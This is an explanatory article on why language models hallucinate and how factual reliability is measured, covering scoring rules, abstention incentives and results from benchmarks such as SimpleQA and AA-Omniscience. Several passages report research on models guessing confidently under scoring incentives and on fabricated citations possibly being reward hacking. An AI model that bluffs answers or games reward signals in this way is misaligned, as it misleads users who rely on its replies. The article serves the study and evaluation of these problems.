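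Several national exams have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint that notes this precedent, proposes stating the penalty in the test question itself, which makes it an open rubric. It also proposes that developers apply open rubrics to the benchmarks they already care about, because separate hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards. The stated rule can instead reward abstaining. Giving credit of t for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive as a penalty of L, and Kalai and colleagues used this form because it is easier to understand. A model told that abstaining earns 75 percent credit should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

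### Two answers and a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all the SimpleQA questions to see whether open rubrics would change a developer's choices. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer was the reply. Otherwise, the reply was "I don't know".

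The table shows results per 100 questions, first without the safeguard and then with it. The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the published score when each wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score, open rubric, L = 0 | Score, open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
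| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raised every score at every penalty, including zero. But at a penalty of zero, abstaining could not improve a score, so the safeguard had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains at that penalty are therefore little evidence about the effect of abstaining.

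Stating the rubric by itself led models to abstain more as the threshold rose in all but one case, but they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile depends on the scoring rule. It can't show that scoring rules made these models guess, because nobody trained the same model under different rules and compared the results.

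### Changing the instructions and changing the training

In *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), telling 11 leading models that wrong answers would lose points did very little to stop them guessing. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, and were allowed to abstain and asked to maximise their expected score. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99 percent confidence. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, although more than 10 percent of their answers were wrong.

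This result is much worse for open rubrics than the one in Nature. Some of the models were older, and most of the questions required reasoning. Models may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than an error in their own calculations, which would explain why the stated penalty worked better on SimpleQA.

Changing the reward in training worked far better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed deduction for an error. With no deduction, the model always answered and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. With a deduction of 1, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained on about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but 10 percent of the easier ones. On competition mathematics, raising the deduction from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's errors from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but at 10 the model abstained on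 a third of the problems.

So rewards do shape guessing, but a developer can easily make a model abstain too much. With a deduction of 20, the puzzle model abstained on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this happens if "I don't know" is rewarded directly. By their rule, training is safe from this collapse as long as an attempt earns more on average than an abstention. None of their runs that met this condition collapsed, including runs on school mathematics with a small model that was right on 70 percent of the problems it attempted. Giving that model 0.75 points for an abstention and 1 for a right answer would fail the condition, and training could then push it towards abstaining on problems it could solve. A threshold that works well in a test may therefore be a bad reward in training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a related problem, a sharp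 drop in a model's accuracy on answerable questions when it was not penalised for abstaining on them.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly, and did not match models trained for a single penalty. Kalai and colleagues hope for one model that guesses or abstains as instructed. This evidence suggests that such a model is possible, but that stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough to produce that behavior.

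### Benchmarks, users or reward models?

Even if rewards cause guessing, it is unclear where those rewards come from. Kalai and colleagues emphasise benchmarks because developers use the scores to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the influence is, and their own results suggest it has limits, since OpenAI and Anthropic both evidently accepted some loss of accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although abstaining lowered its SimpleQA accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when given no rubric, and got nine more right per 100 when the instructions told it to guess.

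Several critics point instead to the people who use and rate the models. Wei Xing, an assistant professor of mathematics, argued in a response to the preprint that users want confident answers to any question and that companies have a business reason to supply them. Xing added that working out whether to answer takes extra computation. The safeguard in the Nature experiment supports this, since it requires two answers and a judgement, while an ordinary reply requires only one answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance.

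Such preferences can enter a model through the reward model, which learns from human rankings. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes worse calibration to this kind of training and to benchmark scoring. It also cites evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a similar explanation, that training on human feedback rewards fluent assertion whether or not the model has grounds for it. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, list human feedback among the methods that reduce hallucination. Both views may be right, since raters can easily mark down a conspiracy theory but would have to look up a founding year to find out that it was invented.

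Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to test the incentive explanation directly. Naboulsi criticizes Kalai and colleagues for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two in an experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. A model is unlikely to know the source in either of the last two groups, so if it invents citations only because it lacks knowledge, it should behave much the same on both.

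Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after it. Asking for citations also increased fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in the original pretrained ones. A preference model given only surface features, such as the number of citations, favoured the post-trained output 86 percent of the time. But fabrication did not rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, contrary to the prediction Naboulsi made before collecting the data. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, which alone might explain why asking for citations increased fabrication. Naboulsi concludes that incentives are a possible but unproven cause, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

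Together, these studies make a good case that post-training rewards are a major cause of guessing, but a much weaker one that public benchmarks are the main source of those rewards. If reward models matter more, putting open rubrics on every leaderboard would help less than the Nature paper suggests, because raters would still prefer confident answers. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain guessing, since a small program that Nguyen and colleagues trained on their models' internal signals was better than the models at deciding when to abstain.

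### Must a language model hallucinate?

Theorem 1 holds for every language model, including post-trained ones, but it constrains only those with a small δ. Suppose the earlier birthday model learns to answer "I don't know" for the 200 people whose dates it lacks, and so makes no errors. The rule still rejects 200 true dates, so twice the misclassification rate is still 20 percent. But the training text gave dates for these people and never "I don't know", so δ rises from zero to 20 percentage points. The lower bound on the error rate then falls just below zero, which any model satisfies.

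That is why the preprint says hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, models that have had pretraining alone. It also explains the Nature paper's claim that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated. Calibration there means matching the probabilities of the training text. A model that abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong is poorly calibrated in this sense, even though its confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. The preprint calls the useful property "behavioral calibration", which means answering only when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

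An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala covered neither questions nor abstentions, and its definition of a fact is also a limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. If the travel sites' date of 1911 for the Tarnholt institute is in those documents, it counts as a fact, and a true date that no document contains counts as a hallucination.

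A separate family of proofs comes from the theory of computation. One of them, summarised in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), shows that no computable model can match every possible computable truth, so any model will fail on some inputs. But such a failure is a hallucination only if the model answers instead of abstaining. Imamura found that when a system may abstain, the limit falls on how many questions it can answer. For example, no program can correctly say "yes" to every statement that standard arithmetic proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, and abstain or answer correctly on everything else. It can avoid all errors, but only by sometimes abstaining on questions that have an answer. Everyday factual questions, such as when an election office opens, are not undecidable in this way. Imamura also notes that this is a worst-case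 result and gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that some hallucination is guaranteed and that benchmarks and reward models add to it. The first claim is too strong for a model that is allowed to abstain. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for abstention and argues that every way of answering sacrifices something. In its example, a model knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. An invented 15 percent tariff cut would be false, and a bare "I don't know" would withhold what the model does know. The model could also say that the countries were negotiating and that it doesn't know the outcome. That reply is true and uses everything the model knows, but the paper objects that users may find it irritating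 and unsatisfying.

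## How is factual reliability measured?

A factual test consists of questions, an answer key, a way of comparing answers with the key, and a rule for turning the results into a score. The best-known tests differ in all of these, so a model that looks reliable on one can look unreliable on another.

### Questions that people get wrong

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA* to test for errors that models learn from people. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, a popular belief that the answer key lists as false.

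The three researchers wrote the questions themselves, aiming for ones that some people would answer falsely. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, without trying them on the model.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore get a perfect score, so TruthfulQA also measures whether each answer is informative. With the best set of instructions, GPT-3 answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, but only 21 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access scored 94 and 87 percent on the same two measures.

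People did this judging, which is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller GPT-3 model on the human verdicts to replace them. Its verdicts matched theirs on 90 to 96 percent of answers from models not used in its training. Most later tests also use a grader model, a language model that judges another model's answers.

### Short questions with one answer

A typical question from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment, is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (answer: Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how hired trainers wrote the questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would never change. A second trainer answered it without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. Each question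 also had to be hard enough that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

The grader model sees the question, the key and the answer, and marks the answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report accuracy and also the share of attempted questions that the model got right. They combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. For a model with c correct answers, i incorrect answers and a abstentions, it works out as

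F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

The F-score has a loophole, which Wei and colleagues credit to Adam Kalai. A model that is more than 50 percent sure of an answer always raises its expected F-score by giving it, and for most models the threshold is lower. Answering instead of abstaining adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. At an F-score of 30 percent, a model gains by guessing when it is only 16 percent sure. Wei and colleagues say that a fixed penalty for each wrong answer would fix this, but that the tester would have to choose the penalty somewhat arbitrarily.

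*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, cut to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, so a model's knowledge of one narrow subject affected its score too much. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed.

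They also changed how the grader marks numerical answers. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the answer key gives 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 wrong, but the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 percent on the same 1,073 questions.

### Expert knowledge with a penalty for error

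AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

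Another question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in Loveless v. Diehl, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. The answer is Faulkner County. A model loses a point for answering "Polk County" but nothing for saying it doesn't know. The instructions before each question include a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they omit the size of the penalty, so this is only partly an open rubric.

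The grader can also mark an answer partly correct. The heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, for instance, and "25" is right but not precise enough. With p such answers, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the questions the model got right. It measures what a model does when it lacks the correct answer, not how often a user will meet an error. A model with 950 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 90 percent, although only 4.5 percent of its responses are wrong. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate if it abstains often enough. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis'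 results page for the current version.

### Two models on 1,000 questions

Suppose model A gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 360 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 500 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 400. Neither gives partly correct answers.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| F-score | 61.2% | 62.5% |
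| Hallucination rate | 90% | 20% |
| Net score (an error costs 1 point) | 24 | 40 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −48 | 20 |

Model A is ahead only on accuracy. It has 100 more right answers than B and 260 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 100/260, or about 0.38, of the credit for a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their test might lower the penalty to half a point. B would still lead under that rule, by 45 to 42.

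If the penalty for an error exceeds 5 points, B's score also falls below zero, and a program that always abstained would beat both models. Even with a penalty of 1 point, such a program would have come fourth among the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results, because most of them had negative scores.

None of these measures penalize an abstention, though it may still inconvenience the user. If each abstention loses half a point because the user then has to phone the institute, A's net score becomes 22 and B's becomes 20, which puts A ahead again. Someone choosing a model therefore has to estimate how much harm an error and an abstention would each do in the intended use. A published leaderboard already has such a judgment built into its scoring. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, the company's overall index gives accuracy twice the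 weight of the non-hallucination rate (100 percent minus the hallucination rate). Under that weighting, A would get 43 and B would get 60.

### Long answers

SimpleQA tests only answers of a few words, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on it also writes accurate long answers. A biography can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so grading the whole text as right or wrong gives little information about its accuracy.

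FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides such a text into short claims. A typical prompt asks for a person's biography. A language model splits the reply into statements such as "she was born in Oslo" and "she studied law", and a grader checks each of them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all the replies:

FActScore = average of (supported claims / all claims)

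This formula has no term for what a reply leaves out, so a biography consisting of one true sentence gets 100 percent. LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, comes with a measure that also rewards detail. Its grader looks up each claim with Google searches. If S claims are supported and U are not, and a reader would want K supported claims, then

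precision = S / (S + U)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reply with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 80 percent. If K is 64, its F1@K is 70 percent, while a reply with one supported claim gets about 3 percent. If K is 20, the longer reply gets 89 percent. The tester has to decide how much to reward detail when choosing K, just as they have to decide how much to penalize errors.

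Claim-level rates can make long answers look safer than they are. If 2 percent of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that a reply of n claims contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each claim in a reply independently has a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that the reply contains at least one false claim is 2 percent for a single claim, 18 percent for 10 claims, 45 percent for 30 and 64 percent for 50. Most 50-claim replies would therefore contain a false statement, even though the error rate per claim is the same at every length.

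In practice, errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people may get almost every claim in a biography wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer replies. If each reply contains 20 claims and 2 percent of all claims are wrong, the share of replies with an error can range from 2 percent, if the faulty replies are wrong throughout, to 40 percent, if no reply has more than one error. Calculating one rate from the other therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

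Adding true statements to a reply can also lower its claim-level error rate without correcting the error. The reply "Henrik Vass directs the Tarnholt institute" contains one claim, which is false. If the model adds nine true statements about rivers, only 10 percent of its claims are false, but the user still has the wrong director. The claim-level rate suits an editor who will check a long text line by line. A person who acts on the whole reply needs the response-level rate or, better, a check of whether the claim that answers the question is true.

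### Wrong keys and leaked questions

Answer keys contain errors too. To check SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of its questions, and concluded that about 3 percent were faulty. One asked what year John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was in an exhibition in Vancouver, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015. Two outsiders who checked parts of TruthfulQA disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of the key, though the researchers suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes.

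Selecting hard questions makes the problem worse. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in the test. This may be one reason Haas and colleagues found so many problems. Before checking for conflicting sources, they had repeatedly favoured questions that leading models missed. They then dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12 percent, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

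Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter little when the best models get only half the questions right, but they matter more as scores rise. If the key is wrong on 3 percent of the questions and a model scores 95 percent, those mistakes could account for three fifths of the model's apparent errors.

Another risk is contamination, which occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data. SimpleQA is vulnerable because it is entirely public, and a model that has seen its questions and answers may do much better on the test than on similar facts elsewhere. A model can legitimately learn the underlying facts from Wikipedia, which is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, because the test measures recall of such facts.

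Keeping most questions secret reduces this risk. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it said it was publishing 600 of the test's 6,000 questions. Version 1.1, from October 2026, replaces those 600 with a new public sample. When that version launched, the net scores of 86 models on the new public questions and the private ones differed by an average of 0.2 points. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the models had had little chance to train on the new sample. The difference is mainly useful as a baseline, because if scores on the public questions later rise above those on the private ones, contamination is the likely cause.

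### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests meant to stay hard for years now become saturated within months. Haas and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as saturated, along with the older trivia sets that SimpleQA was meant to replace.

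Test developers can remove easy questions, but this makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the first version. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, repaired faulty ones and added new ones, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on v1.1, although the models have not changed.

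In the two-model example, suppose the tester removes 300 questions that both models answered correctly. Model A now has 300 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Its accuracy drops from 60 to 43 percent and its net score from 24 to −9. Model B's net score drops from 40 to 14. Their hallucination rates stay at 90 and 20 percent because that measure excludes correct answers. Repaired and newly added questions can still change the hallucination rate, so it is not safe to compare between v1 and v1.1 either.

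### How reliable is the grader?

Language models can easily compare a short answer with a key, and the available checks on their grading are mostly reassuring. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with the grader on two. But when they examined 56 answers from the third trainer that the grader had marked wrong, 15 were right. Those 15 were a small share of the trainer's 1,000 answers but more than a quarter of the apparent errors. As models improve and make fewer real errors, grading mistakes like these will make up more of the reported error rate.

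Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature to find answers that it graded inconsistently. The verdicts varied most on approximate numbers, hedged answers, claims that the information does not exist, and correct answers with extra details. Modern chatbots often give such answers, so a test whose grader is inconsistent on them may partly measure how a model phrases things.

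Replacing the grader can also change the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models each mark the same 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairs of a model and its successor, and in all five the newer model was clearly harsher or more lenient than its predecessor.

| Old grader → new grader | Average change in marks |
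|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts went in different directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so nobody could have corrected for them in advance. Averaging several marks from the same grader made the marks steadier but no closer to human ones. It did help to have the old and new graders mark the same small set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest needed about 100.

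Sunkavalli limits these findings to essay marking. Comparing "Polk County" with "Faulkner County" leaves a grader far less room for judgement, so shifts on factual tests are probably much smaller. They can still matter when many answers are borderline. Suppose 50 of model B's 400 abstentions were hedged guesses, and a stricter grader marks them wrong. B's accuracy stays at 50 percent, but its net score falls from 40 to 35 and its hallucination rate rises from 20 to 30 percent.

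AA-Omniscience had three graders between November 2025 and August 2026: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis made the first change because the old grader was no longer available. When it announced the August change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point. But AA-Omniscience made up only 12 percent of that index at the time, so a model's accuracy and non-hallucination rate could both have changed by five points and moved the index by only 0.6. The company applied the new graders to all its published results, so current scores are comparable with each other. Even without the new questions, the change of grader means that a score quoted in early 2026 is not safely comparable with one from the autumn.

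### Hard questions and ordinary use

All of these tests overrepresent questions that models find hard, which helps testers tell strong models apart but makes the scores useless as estimates of ordinary error rates. An accuracy of 50 percent on SimpleQA, for example, does not mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are wrong. Even *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which bases its closed-book questions on what interests many users, keeps only those that remain difficult.

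The filter can also favour some models over others. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. GPT-4o and Anthropic's later models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 then did significantly worse on the new set than on the original SimpleQA, while OpenAI's o4-mini did better. The filter probably explains some of this, but not all, because the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 models hardly changed even though the filter also used a Gemini model.

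Most tests avoid facts that change, which is their biggest gap for questions about institutions. Wei and colleagues required answers that would stay the same forever, and did not let trainers get around this by adding "as of 2023". "Who directs the Tarnholt institute?" would therefore not qualify, and a model that still named Jonas Reuter would lose no points. The first version of AA-Omniscience favoured recent information, but fewer than 2 percent of its questions relied on facts first published in 2025, the year it came out. Its questions were also all in English, and many of the sources came from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. A model could score well on these tests and still give many outdated answers about a town hall in Portugal.

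### No search and no credit for hedging

These tests switch off web search, which many chatbots now use. With search and other tools on, the models that Haas and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified. A closed-book score of 50 percent is therefore almost useless for predicting how well a chatbot that searches would answer the same questions.

Closed-book tests still have a purpose. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge of its own to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP" in software and almost certainly means the Model Context Protocol. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence". A model also has to recognise that it lacks an answer before it decides to look one up. AA-Omniscience partly tests this, because it counts a model's reply that it would need tools to answer as an abstention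 rather than an error. These are good reasons to measure recall and abstention separately, but they don't justify presenting the result as the error rate of a product that searches.

Benchmarks differ in how they score hedged answers. Hedging does not affect the mark on SimpleQA, so "possibly 1963, but I am not sure" is graded the same as "1963", whether the year is right or wrong. On TruthfulQA, a model can express uncertainty and still be marked truthful.

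Tests also differ in how they grade responses that give several candidate answers. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model might say that they are either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie. The original SimpleQA instructions classify such an answer as incorrect. Haas and colleagues classify it as not attempted, unless the model eventually settles on one candidate. They did this so that a model could not earn a point by listing several guesses.

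Their concern is a good argument against simply giving partial credit for hedges, since a model could then add "possibly" to everything. It is safer to ask for a confidence as a percentage and score that. Wei and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with SimpleQA, and found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. One standard measure, the Brier score, averages the following over all answers, with the outcome being 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

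(stated confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer of "1963" scores 0.90 at 95 percent confidence but only 0.04 at 20 percent, so models benefit from admitting uncertainty. A model could still get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense at 0 percent confidence, so testers have to report accuracy as well. The method also measures only the confidence that a model states on request. A model that is well calibrated in a test may still write "It opened in 1963" without expressing doubt when a user doesn't ask how confident it is.

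## Have models become more reliable since GPT-3?

Models have mostly become more reliable since GPT-3, though no single test covers the whole period. GPT-3's best-known scores come from TruthfulQA, which has since become too easy to separate strong models, and the newest scores come from AA-Omniscience, which appeared five years after GPT-3. The many comparisons made in between usually cover only a model and its predecessor. A model can also become more reliable by knowing more facts, abstaining more often when it doesn't know an answer, or making fewer errors in ordinary conversations, and it can do any of these without the others.

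### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Size alone did not make early models more truthful. GPT-3 answered 58 percent of the questions on TruthfulQA truthfully, and the largest models tested were generally the least truthful, probably because a larger model learns more of everything, including popular misconceptions. Post-training helped more. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

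"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that the rate of closed-domain hallucination fell from 41 percent for GPT-3 to 21 percent for InstructGPT. Closed-domain hallucination means adding information that is absent from a text the user has supplied, for instance in a summary. Because the rate measures how faithfully a model sticks to a document, it is weak evidence of how accurately the model answers closed-book questions, where it has no document to draw on.

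According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factuality tests, which were designed to provoke mistakes. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training, and most of its lead appeared afterwards.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 Nature paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, tested three families of models, including OpenAI's from early GPT-3 to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Newer models got more right, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. People asked to check the answers often missed these errors. The researchers also found no range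 of easy questions where users could count on the models to make no mistakes.

Accuracy went up, so "less reliable" in the title refers to how predictable the errors are. When an early model wandered off the subject, its user could see that the answer was useless. Only the geography and science tasks are much like the factual questions discussed here. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-4.

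### More right answers and more wrong ones

OpenAI's reasoning models of April 2025, o3 and o4-mini, showed the same pattern. Their system card compares them with the earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, an OpenAI test of questions about people. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
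|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, 12 correctly and 17 incorrectly. With a penalty of one point per error, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26, although o3 looks clearly better by accuracy alone. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result partly to its size, since smaller models know less.

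The same problem is more pronounced in biographies. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of results on FActScore and LongFact, shows that about 24 percent of o3's claims in FActScore biographies were wrong, compared with 3.7 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The figure for the older GPT-4o appears to have been 5.6 percent. GPT-5's error rate was therefore only about a third lower than GPT-4o's, and most of its sixfold improvement over o3 on this test made up for o3 being less accurate than GPT-4o.

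### GPT-5 in ordinary conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also includes a test closer to everyday use. Models with web access answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grader model, also with web access, checked the replies for factual errors. The results are in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Right claims per response |
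|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Only the first column of figures includes minor errors, which is why the two columns can be so close even though each response contains several claims.

The reasoning version of GPT-5 had 78 percent fewer responses with a major error than o3, and it made nearly as many correct claims. The fast version's improvement over GPT-4o is harder to judge because it also made fewer claims overall. Based on calculations from the table, GPT-4o made about 1.0 wrong claims per response and the fast version about 0.6, but correct claims also fell by 13 percent.

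People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, that much disagreement makes it impossible to establish whether a model's true error rate is 4 percent or 7 percent. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same grader marked all four.

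Accuracy without web access hardly changed with GPT-5. On SimpleQA, o3 got 54 percent of questions right and 46 percent wrong, so it never abstained. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got 55 percent right and 40 percent wrong, and nearly all of the drop in errors came from declining to answer about one question in twenty. The fast version got 46 percent right and 47 percent wrong, compared with 44 and 52 percent for GPT-4o.

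After an update that October, however, OpenAI reported slightly worse results for GPT-5 on SimpleQA. Accuracy fell from 46 percent for the August version to 44 percent, and the share of wrong answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. Changes this small may be noise.

### The setback at GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Its safety report, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), covered disallowed content, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and images, but included no hallucination test. OpenAI published hallucination figures for GPT-5.1 a month later, when it used the model as a baseline for GPT-5.2.

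OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors and gives the numbers only in charts. Lyubimova, writing for the site AIGazine, reported the values with search on. A blog post by stephenvantran, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), relayed Mashable's report of what appear to be the values with search off. All these values are for the reasoning versions.

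| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, search on | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, search on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Hallucination rate as reported, search off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

These figures are second-hand, but those for GPT-5.1 match a first-hand source. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports that 91.2 percent of GPT-5.1's answers were error-free with search and 87.3 percent without, which implies the same error rates as the table, 8.8 and 12.7 percent. The match also suggests that the table's last row counts responses rather than claims. For GPT-5.2, the announcement implies error rates of 6.1 and 12.0 percent, slightly higher than those in the table.

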